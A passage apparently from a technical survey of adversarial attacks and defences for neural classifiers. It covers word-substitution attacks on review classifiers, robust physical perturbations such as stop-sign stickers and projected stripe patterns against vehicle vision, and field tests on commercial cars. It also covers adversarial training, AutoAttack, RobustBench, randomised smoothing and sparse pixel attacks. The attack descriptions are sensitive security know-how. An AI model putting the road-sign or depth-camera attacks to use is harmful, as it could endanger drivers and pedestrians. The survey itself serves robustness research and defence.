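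Papernot and colleagues kept only the signs of the derivatives and looked for a dictionary word in roughly the right direction. For example, the current word might have the three-number embedding (0.2, 0.5, −0.1). If the derivatives of the current class have the signs plus, minus and plus, the replacement should have a lower first number, a higher second and a lower third. A word at (0.1, 0.9, −0.4) meets all three conditions, while one at (0.6, 0.7, −0.3) meets only two. The attack substitutes the best-matching word, runs the network again, and moves on to another word if the answer has not changed.

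This search ignores distance, so the best match may be far from the original word, where the derivatives no longer describe the network well. The derivatives are more useful for narrowing 10,000 words down to a few candidates, which the attacker can then try on the network.

The attack targeted a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. It changed the network's classification of all 2,000 training reviews by replacing an average of 9.18 words per review, in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. In one case, replacing the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent" made the network label the review positive.

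That sentence is ungrammatical but still plainly negative, so it counts as an adversarial example. The method doesn't guarantee this, though. Replacing "terrible" with "excellent" could also change the network's answer, and the new answer might be right. The 100% success rate measures how often the answer changed, whether or not a reader would still judge the review the same way. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to later work. The spammer in the 2004 study by Dalvi and colleagues faced a stricter test when limited to synonyms. The network was also weak, correctly classifying 100% of its training reviews but only 78.21% of new ones.

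### Surviving a change of view

An attacker who alters a physical object does not control the image that reaches the network. The camera moves, the light changes, and the printer may reproduce colours inaccurately. A perturbation that only just changes the label in one image can easily fail in the next image.

The toy classifier returns A at (0.6, 0.3), and raising x₂ to 0.37 makes it return B. If dim light then lowers both features by 0.1, to 0.5 and 0.27, the logits become 1.46 for A and 1.31 for B, so the attack fails. Raising x₂ to 0.41 instead makes the classifier return B in either light, but it increases the perturbation from 0.07 to 0.11.

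Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a general way to find such perturbations, called expectation over transformation. (It is the averaging technique that researchers later used to break randomised defences.) For an original x, an altered version x′ and a random transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, the attacker maximises the average over many choices of t of:

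log(probability of the target class for t(x′)) − λ × (distance between t(x′) and t(x))

The first term rewards attacks that still succeed after the transformation. The second keeps the altered object looking like the original, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. At each step the algorithm draws a fresh batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one and uses the average to update the object.

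For solid objects, the transformation is drawing the object from some viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface pattern, plus a constant, so the derivatives are easy to compute. The attack uses them to repaint the surface without changing the shape. In simulation, the classifier assigned 200 objects repainted this way to the chosen wrong class from 83.4% of random viewpoints on average.

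Athalye and colleagues then printed two objects in 3D, after adding camera noise and printing errors to the transformations. They photographed each object 100 times. The network labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and gave it another wrong label in 16. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. It made no mistakes on unaltered prints. The researchers knew the network's weights, but their results show that changes of view do not by themselves prevent an attack. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

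### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to road signs. They worried that simulated transformations would miss some physical effects, so they also used photographs of real signs at different distances and angles and in different light. They then minimised a sum of three terms:

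λ × (size of the change) + (penalty for colours a printer cannot reproduce) + (average loss for the target class over all the images)

Eykholt and colleagues used a mask to confine the change to a few patches on the sign. To place the patches, they first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favours concentrated changes, and noted where the changes clustered. They then ran it again with the mask over those areas. This produced black and white stickers that looked like graffiti.

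The stickers made a network label a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 test positions, from 5 to 40 feet away. The researchers also filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away, and sampled every tenth frame. The stickers produced the intended wrong label in 84.8% of these frames. On a second network, similar stickers worked in 80% of the positions and 87.5% of the sampled frames.

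These networks had an easier job than the one in a car, because they only had to name a sign that somebody had already found and cropped out of the picture by hand. The attackers also knew the networks' weights. With less careful cropping, the stickers produced the attackers' chosen answer about 70% of the time on the first network and 60% on the second, although the networks still gave some wrong answer very often. Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of the attack could also fool object detectors, which find the sign themselves.

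### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial recognition system in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to its workings. This showed that such attacks were possible, but not how many cars they would work on.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented in February 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the American market. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the recognition system, including the sticker attack, once with each of two surrogate models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car. The researchers drove past each altered sign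 three times.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer to other models. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed against all four cars.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack on such a car has to hide the sign at every moment the car might detect it. An attack with a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments has only a 35% chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach. Earlier papers usually reported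 an average over frames or distances, which would give this attack a score of 90%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated some published results to allow for memory, success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew the model's weights.

A car's memory helps an attack that makes the car detect a sign that is not there, because one mistaken detection may be enough. With a 10% chance at each of ten moments, the attack would succeed 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not test such attacks on the cars.

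Memory cannot explain all of the failures, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the two successful attacks both fooled a car that had it. Poor transfer from the surrogates is probably another reason. The test conditions may also have mattered, since the cars drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and had plenty of time to detect each sign. The results are good evidence that a high success rate on research models does not carry over to cars in general, but the two successful attacks show that a popular brand can still be vulnerable.

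### Stripes and stereo cameras

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. Software matches each point in the left image to the same point in the right image and measures how far it has shifted, a quantity called the disparity. Nearby objects shift more:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / disparity

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a disparity of 25 pixels means the object is 20 metres away. But if the object has identical stripes every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one image to the neighbouring stripe in the other. That error would change the disparity to 35 pixels, putting the object at 14.3 metres, or to 15 pixels, putting it at 33.3 metres.

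In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described work by a team led by Sara Rampazzi. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made an autonomous vehicle's system judge part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern could be enough. The team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement gives no figures for the size or frequency of the errors.

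This attack exploits an ambiguity in the images themselves and, unlike the Jacobian-based attack, does not depend on the weights of a particular network. Conventional algorithms therefore make the same mistake. Rampazzi pointed out that the mistake can also happen without an attacker, because an ordinary fence has the right kind of pattern. Her team's defence for conventional algorithms recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing a wrong match. For AI systems, the team changed how the models respond to such patterns rather than relying on training with more examples.

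Other work suggests that the pattern's details matter. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating a texture worked in digital tests but poorly on a printed patch. Adding regular gaps between the repeats, which turned the texture into stripes, made the patch much more effective. The striped patch also fooled a commercial depth camera. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), patches found by searching through possible patterns were more effective than patches optimised pixel by pixel, and transferred better between models.

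### Attacks outside research

It is hard to know how often people attack recognition systems in practice. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like ordinary vandalism, so someone who found them on a sign might not realise they were meant to fool a car. A malicious app with a few unnecessary permissions would not stand out either. Spammers do adapt their messages to filters, but, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out, they do not need to keep their changes small.

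In August 2026, Benchmark.pl's *Nakleił na Toyotę Yaris "pelerynę niewidkę". AI nie wiedziała, co widzi* described a Toyota Yaris covered in a pattern intended to confuse image-recognition systems, though people could still see the car. The evidence that the pattern worked came from the creator of the noRecognition project.

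## Adversarial training and how robust networks are now, 2017 to 2026

The two defences that survived the tests by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018 both trained networks on adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues had tried a simple version in their 2016 paper, adding adversarial examples to the training set once. Current adversarial training generates new examples at every training step, so they always target the network's latest weights.

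### The worst case within a limit

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard formulation. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has changed each example in the most damaging way the threat model permits:

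minimise over θ: average over examples (x, y) of [maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here x is an image, y is its label, L is the loss, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, such as all those that change no pixel by more than ε. The maximisation inside the brackets is an attack on the network, and the minimisation outside them trains it. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no attack restricted to S can make the network misclassify it.

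Each training step attacks a batch of images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a correct direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for networks with ReLUs or for attacks that find only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

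### Projected gradient descent

For the attack, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes many small fast gradient sign steps and moves the image back whenever it leaves the permitted region, much as the attack by Biggio and colleagues had done in 2013:

new x = Π(x + α × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x))

The step size is α, and the projection Π returns the nearest permitted image. With an L-infinity limit, it caps each pixel's total change at ε.

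The toy classifier from the earlier sections has logits of 4x₁ − 2x₂ for class A and x₁ + 3x₂ for class B. In this example, the input (0.6, 0.3) belongs to A, the limit ε on the change to each feature is 0.05, and the step size α is 0.03. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ both increase the loss, so the first step moves the input to (0.57, 0.33), where A still leads by 0.06. The second step moves it to (0.54, 0.36), which changes each feature by 0.06 and exceeds the limit, so the projection moves it back to (0.55, 0.35). The logits there are 1.5 for A and 1.6 for B, so the attack succeeds.

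A single step of 0.05 would have reached the same point, because this classifier is linear. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so several small steps usually find a higher loss than one large step.

PGD can miss the worst perturbation. To check how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues took a few images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they accepted that a few isolated, more damaging perturbations might exist.

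Training against a single fast gradient sign step takes much less computation, but the network can learn to resist only that attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained this way with a perturbation limit of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 84.89% but a robust accuracy of 0.00% under a stronger attack. With a limit of 4/255, the same method gave a robust accuracy of 61.58%.

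### The results of 2017

On MNIST, with changes limited to 0.3 per pixel, the network of Mądry and colleagues classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range, clean accuracy was 87.3% and robust accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached a clean accuracy of 95.2%. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant "but still far from satisfactory".

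They also found that robust networks have to be larger. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of permitted perturbations around each training image, not just the images themselves, so its boundary has to be more complicated. Small networks that learned MNIST well with ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made a standard network ten times wider.

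### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Published robustness figures were hard to compare because everyone chose their own attack and settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed two features of PGD for many inflated results. These were its fixed step size and its use of the ordinary training loss, which has almost no gradient when a network is very confident. They combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning:

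1. **Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss.** It starts with large steps. If too few of them raise the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
2. **Auto-PGD with a ratio of logits.** This uses the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB.** This looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, again trying nine targets.
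4. **Square Attack.** This makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

In its basic form, the ratio loss is:

loss = −(correct class's logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the others have 4 and 1, the loss is −1/4. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −100/400, which is the same. Enormous logits therefore don't block this attack, though they helped defensively distilled networks resist some earlier ones.

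An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Using different attacks matters because a network can resist one and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss but 0.00% with the ratio loss. Another resisted FAB completely, but its accuracy fell to 20.44% under Square Attack. Croce and Hein retested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and one fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. A public version of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost only three points, falling to 44.04%.

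AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because it can miss adversarial examples. If a network classifies 94 of 100 images correctly and AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for 19 of those 94, the network's robust accuracy is at most 75%. Talluri reports that a later attack was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the test into a public ranking with fixed limits on perturbation size, which for L-infinity are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. To avoid rewarding gradient masking, it admits only networks that have usable gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude many of the defences that researchers had broken, including purifiers that add random noise. The ranking also records any lower robust accuracy found by an adaptive attack.

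### What raised the scores

The table shows how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved at the 8/255 limit.

| Year of method | Main ingredients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled pictures | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra pictures and a much larger network | 65.87% |
| 2024 | 500 million training samples, most of them generated | 73.71% |
| 2024 | The same, plus a filter added after training | 75.28% |

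Training data made the largest difference. In a list from about 2022 by Croce and colleagues, one large architecture had 57.14% robust accuracy when trained on the standard CIFAR-10 images alone, 65.87% with extra real images, and 66.10% with images generated by a diffusion model instead. Larger networks were also more robust. With the same kind of generated data, a small network reached 58.50% and a medium one 63.38%.

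Architecture and training schedule also matter on ImageNet, though their effects are hard to separate. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four networks trained for the 4/255 limit. A ResNet-101 with 44.5 million weights kept 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a Swin-L with 196.5 million kept 62.3%. The ResNet also had a shorter training schedule, and the test used only 1,000 images.

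Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) hold the record of 75.28% with *MeanSparse*. They took the network that had scored 73.71% and, without retraining it, added a filter before each activation function. The filter replaces any value close to its channel's average with the average itself. If a channel has an average of 0.5 and the filter's threshold is 0.05, a value of 0.53 becomes 0.5, while 0.60 passes through unchanged. Amini and colleagues argued that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but that an attacker can exploit them. The filter's derivative is zero for the values it replaces, so gradient masking could account for some of the 1.57-point improvement. This makes it especially important to test the network with adaptive attacks.

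The same method holds the ImageNet record. According to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, the top networks have these accuracies:

| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Bunzel's July 2026 paper reports that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024. The best network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, still fails on at least 24.7% of the pictures when an attacker with full knowledge of the network changes pixel values by about 3% of their range.

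### Where progress might stop

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the quality of the generated pictures, since better pictures lowered the loss and made additional data more useful.

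The formula helped them train the network that scored 73.71%. It also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

To find out why there might be a limit, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had beaten their network. Assuming that people would classify all the other test images correctly, they estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. They judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. Such images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people misclassify them too. Removing them from the test raised the network's score to 79.49%.

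Both estimates are 90%, but the human one comes from three people who worked on the project. The figure of 10³⁰ operations is extrapolated from experiments that used about 10²² in total, on the assumption that training methods stay the same. Later that year, the filter of Amini and colleagues raised the record with almost no extra computation, so better methods can bring gains that the formula does not predict. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that scaling up the methods of 2024 would be a practical solution.

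### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Test | Robust models | Below the best ordinary model | Below the same or a similar architecture | Below exactly the same architecture |
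|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Matching architectures makes the comparison fairer, because the best ordinary models often have better designs as well. The figures are still approximate, since about half of the matches used a related architecture instead of the exact one, and the ordinary accuracies came from published sources with different training recipes.

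Recent robust networks do better than these averages. On CIFAR-10, the record-holding robust network's accuracy on unaltered images is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. It still makes about 13 times as many mistakes on those images (6.4% against 0.5%). For someone who rarely faces an attacker, the added robustness may not justify the extra mistakes, as Goodfellow pointed out in 2018.

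### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Bunzel cites an analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, who concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent. Suppose one feature of an image indicates the right class 95% of the time and is hard to alter. Hundreds of other features each give a very weak hint, but together they identify the class 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse all the weak hints with tiny changes. A classifier that uses them will be 99% accurate until someone attacks it, while one that ignores them will be robust but only 95% accurate. In such a case, no improvement in training can make a classifier both robust and 99% accurate.

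This proves that a trade-off can exist, but not that ordinary photographs have this structure. If the permitted perturbations never change what an image shows, a classifier that always gives the correct label is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Any trade-off must then come from limited data, limited network size or imperfect training. However, Bartoldson and colleagues found that some permitted perturbations do change what people see, so the assumption is not entirely safe.

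The scores are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Between 2017 and 2024, the leading adversarially trained networks improved on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 93.68% in clean accuracy and from about 45% to 73.71% in robust accuracy. More data and larger networks improved both. Designers can also choose the balance, either by giving unaltered images more weight in the training loss or by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. One such combined model came closest to the clean accuracy of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, at 4.27 percentage points lower.

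Every method so far has produced models with lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary models. The gap depends heavily on the dataset and the training, and nobody has shown how much of it is unavoidable for natural images.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Certified methods prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change a network's answer. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Croce and Hein describe an MNIST network for which the two bounds nearly met. Its proven robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack could reduce its accuracy only to 93.96%. Such direct proofs become very difficult for large networks.

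Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. It turns any classifier into a new one that decides by vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of each copy.
2. Classify each noisy copy with the original network.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

A small change to the image can only slightly alter the mixture of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact guarantee in 2019. If the winning class has probability p under the noise, no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the vote:

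R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. With a σ of 0.25, a class that wins 90% of the votes has a certified radius of 0.32, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 0.58.

The toy classifier shows where the formula comes from. The point (0.6, 0.3) is 0.051 from the boundary. With a σ of 0.05, about 84.8% of the noisy copies stay on A's side, and Φ⁻¹(0.848) is 1.03. Multiplying by σ gives a radius of 0.051, which equals the true distance. The boundary here is straight, which is the worst case for a given share of the votes, so for a deep network the true distance is at least R.

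Nobody can measure p exactly, so the method estimates a value that p almost certainly exceeds. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With 1,000 copies, the radius therefore can't exceed about 2.46σ, however robust the classifier is. A larger σ increases the possible radius but makes the noisy images harder to classify. The method also has to run the network many times for each image.

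Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations with an L2 size below 0.5. In 2022 a group led by Nicholas Carlini raised this to 71% by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying each copy. The 71% is higher than RobustBench's 62.12%, but it applies to much smaller perturbations. Changing every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image by 4/255 gives an L2 size of about 6.1, roughly twelve times the certified limit. A certificate also depends on correct software. Talluri describes a test that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying networks.

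### Robustness to one kind of change

Training a network to resist changes that are small by one measure gives little assurance that it will resist changes that are small by another, because the measures allow different changes. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values slightly, for a total L2 size of up to 1.74. An L2 limit of 0.5 rules out a change that large but lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L-infinity limit. RobustBench therefore ranks the two kinds of robustness separately, and different networks lead the two CIFAR-10 rankings.

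Adversarial training can fail even against changes of the kind used in training if they are larger. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network dropped sharply when changes went just above 0.3, the limit used in its training. Adversarially trained networks can also do poorly on some natural changes, such as fog. Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained for L-infinity robustness correctly classified 22.0% to 38.8%. Fog was an unfavourable case, and adversarial training did help on average across many types of corruption.

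An attacker can choose whichever kind of change works best, so average accuracy across attacks is a poor measure of security. Talluri describes a 2023 study by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted only the most damaging attack, accuracy fell below random guessing. The Jacobian-based attack also exceeds the usual limits, since turning a black pixel white changes it by about 32 times the 8/255 that the leading CIFAR-10 networks are trained to withstand.

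## Attacks that change only a few pixels, 2017 to 2026

The Jacobian-based attack limits how many pixels it changes, but not how much each one changes. Stickers on a road sign and broken pixels on a display alter an image in roughly this way. After 2016, researchers looked for sparse attacks that need fewer pixels, run faster or succeed against stronger networks. They also measured how reliable the derivatives used in the original attack are for an attacker.

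### Why a limit on pixels makes the search hard

An attacker who may change k pixels has to decide which ones and what values to give them. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels of an MNIST image. For 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, the number is about 5.5 × 10⁴¹.

Projected gradient descent moves every pixel slightly, so it doesn't have to choose which pixels to change. It works well when the permitted region is convex, meaning that every image between two permitted images is also permitted. A limit on the number of changed pixels makes the region non-convex. If the limit is one pixel, an attacker may turn either of two black pixels white, but the image halfway between those results has two grey pixels and breaks the limit. Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that PGD0, the direct adaptation of projected gradient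 descent to this limit, tends to get stuck on a poor choice of pixels.

Limiting the sum of all the changes, known as the L1 size, gives a convex region but does not force an attacker to use few pixels. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran L1 attacks on ordinary networks and also capped the change to any one colour value at 32/255. The attacks kept a median of 97% of their success by spreading the same total change over more of the image.

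The other difficulty is that a full pixel change is too large for a derivative to predict reliably. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound on the error. It uses the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so an attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. For a change to one pixel:

|actual change in margin − predicted change| ≤ λ × C / 2

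C is the number of colour channels, and λ is the fastest rate at which the pixel's derivatives can change as its value changes. Suppose a greyscale pixel has a derivative of −1 and a λ of 4. Raising it from 0 to 1 should lower the margin by 1, but the error can be as large as 2, so the margin might rise by 1. The maximum error is proportional to the square of the change, so if the pixel moves by only 0.03, the predicted fall is 0.03 and the error is at most 0.0018. The Jacobian-based attack recomputes its derivatives after every step, but this does not solve the problem, because each step makes two full pixel changes.

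### Repairs to the Jacobian-based attack

The original attack needs a target class, and the attacker must decide in advance whether to lighten or darken pixels. Maximal JSMA, which Wiyatno and Xu introduced in 2018, drops both requirements. At each step it scores every pair of pixels for every class and in both directions, including changes that only make the correct class less likely. It then makes the change with the highest score, and stops as soon as the classifier gives any wrong answer. It also records past changes to avoid moving a pixel back and forth.

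On MNIST, Maximal JSMA changed an average of 14.1 pixels, while the original attack changed 17.9 when lightening pixels and 16.9 when darkening them. All these figures are for the probability version, and those for the original count only the easiest target for each image. On CIFAR-10, however, Maximal JSMA changed more features (19.1) than the original did when lightening them (15.5). Having more options at each step does not guarantee fewer changes overall, because the attack still takes the pair that looks best at that step.

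*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, from 2020, dealt with the saliency map's equal weighting of likely and unlikely classes, which Carlini and Wagner had criticised. Weighted JSMA multiplies the derivative of each competing logit by the class's current probability, so the second quantity in the map becomes:

bᵢ = sum over the other classes k of (probability of k) × (derivative of k's logit)

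Suppose the leading class has a probability of 0.5, the target has 0.49, and several other classes have almost zero. Raising a certain pixel lowers the leading class's logit by 4 and raises the logit of one of the near-zero classes by 6. In the original map, bᵢ is +2, so the attack rejects the pixel. With the weights, bᵢ is about −2, so the pixel qualifies. The weighting comes from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability, which contains the same sum.

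Taylor JSMA also multiplies aᵢ and bᵢ by 1 − xᵢ, the amount by which the pixel can still rise. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, while one at 0.2 can rise by 0.8. If their derivatives are the same, the darker pixel scores 64 times as high, because the score is the product of aᵢ and bᵢ and each is 8 times as large.

The table gives results on test images, with a limit of 112 changed features and every wrong class as a target in turn.

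| | Original JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST, pixels changed | 44.6 | 38.1 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10, success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10, colour values changed | 46.1 | 38.8 | 37.5 |

The original attack succeeded 87% of the time on MNIST, down from 97% in 2016, because this network was more accurate. On a second network, about as accurate as the 2016 one, the original succeeded 96.7% of the time and both variants more than 99.5%. The variants were also faster. Attacking 1,000 MNIST images one at a time took 3,964 seconds with the original and 2,797 with Taylor JSMA, mainly because Taylor JSMA needed fewer steps.

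The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack still found smaller perturbations. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* reports that on 100 CIFAR-10 images it succeeded 99.89% of the time and changed an average of 25.0 colour values. But it took about an hour and a half to make nine adversarial examples, while the new variants needed 100 seconds. The results were closer on German traffic signs, where any wrong class counted as a success. A weighted form of Maximal JSMA succeeded on 99.37% of images and changed an average of 15.5 values, compared with 97.81% and 13.6 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The weighted attack took about a fortieth of the time.

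### Attacks without a saliency map

The one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai first posted in 2017, replaces the saliency map with evolutionary search, which needs no derivatives. The search starts with many random choices of pixel position and colour, combines them into new ones, and keeps those that bring the network closest to a mistake.

SparseFool (2019) adapts DeepFool to cross the class boundary by changing few pixels. σ-zero (2025) replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation with useful derivatives. Both attacks try to make the perturbation as small as possible, which is a different task from finding the most effective perturbation within a fixed pixel limit. Zhong and Liu report that SparseFool's success drops drastically when they cut its perturbations to a fixed limit.

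*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used random search. The attack keeps a set of k changed pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others chosen at random. It sets each colour channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1 at random, and keeps the swap only if it brings the network closer to a mistake. The attack doesn't use the network's derivatives. When any wrong class counted as a success, it still beat all the other black-box attacks tested, and even all the white-box attacks, which do use derivatives, on several networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

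Zhong and Liu then found a more effective way to use derivatives, sparse projected gradient descent. They write the perturbation as a product:

perturbation = magnitudes × mask

The mask is 1 for the k chosen pixels and 0 for the others. A mask of ones and zeros cannot change gradually, so the algorithm gives every pixel a continuous score, adjusts the scores with the gradient, and selects the k highest. It adjusts the magnitudes in signed steps, like ordinary projected gradient descent. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack has not succeeded, the algorithm draws new random scores.

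The attack has two versions. One adjusts the magnitudes of only the chosen pixels, and the other adjusts the magnitudes of all pixels, which lets it explore more widely. Zhong and Liu combined both versions with Sparse-RS to form sparse-AutoAttack, a counterpart of AutoAttack.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

Sparse-AutoAttack uses three attacks because each of them does badly on some networks. With 20 pixels changed on CIFAR-10, two networks trained against sparse attacks kept robust accuracies of 75% and 80% or more under sparse projected gradient descent, but only 35% and 61% under Sparse-RS. With 50 pixels changed on ImageNet, sparse projected gradient descent was stronger against one network, reducing its robust accuracy to 30.5%, compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS.

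*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attributes this to how the attacks use the gradient. Sparse projected gradient descent takes every step based on the gradient, even if the step makes the attack less successful. Sparse-RS checks whether each step helps, but chooses pixels without using the gradient. A simple model shows how much the checking matters. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attacker may change 20, and the attack succeeds once ten of those 20 are helpful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

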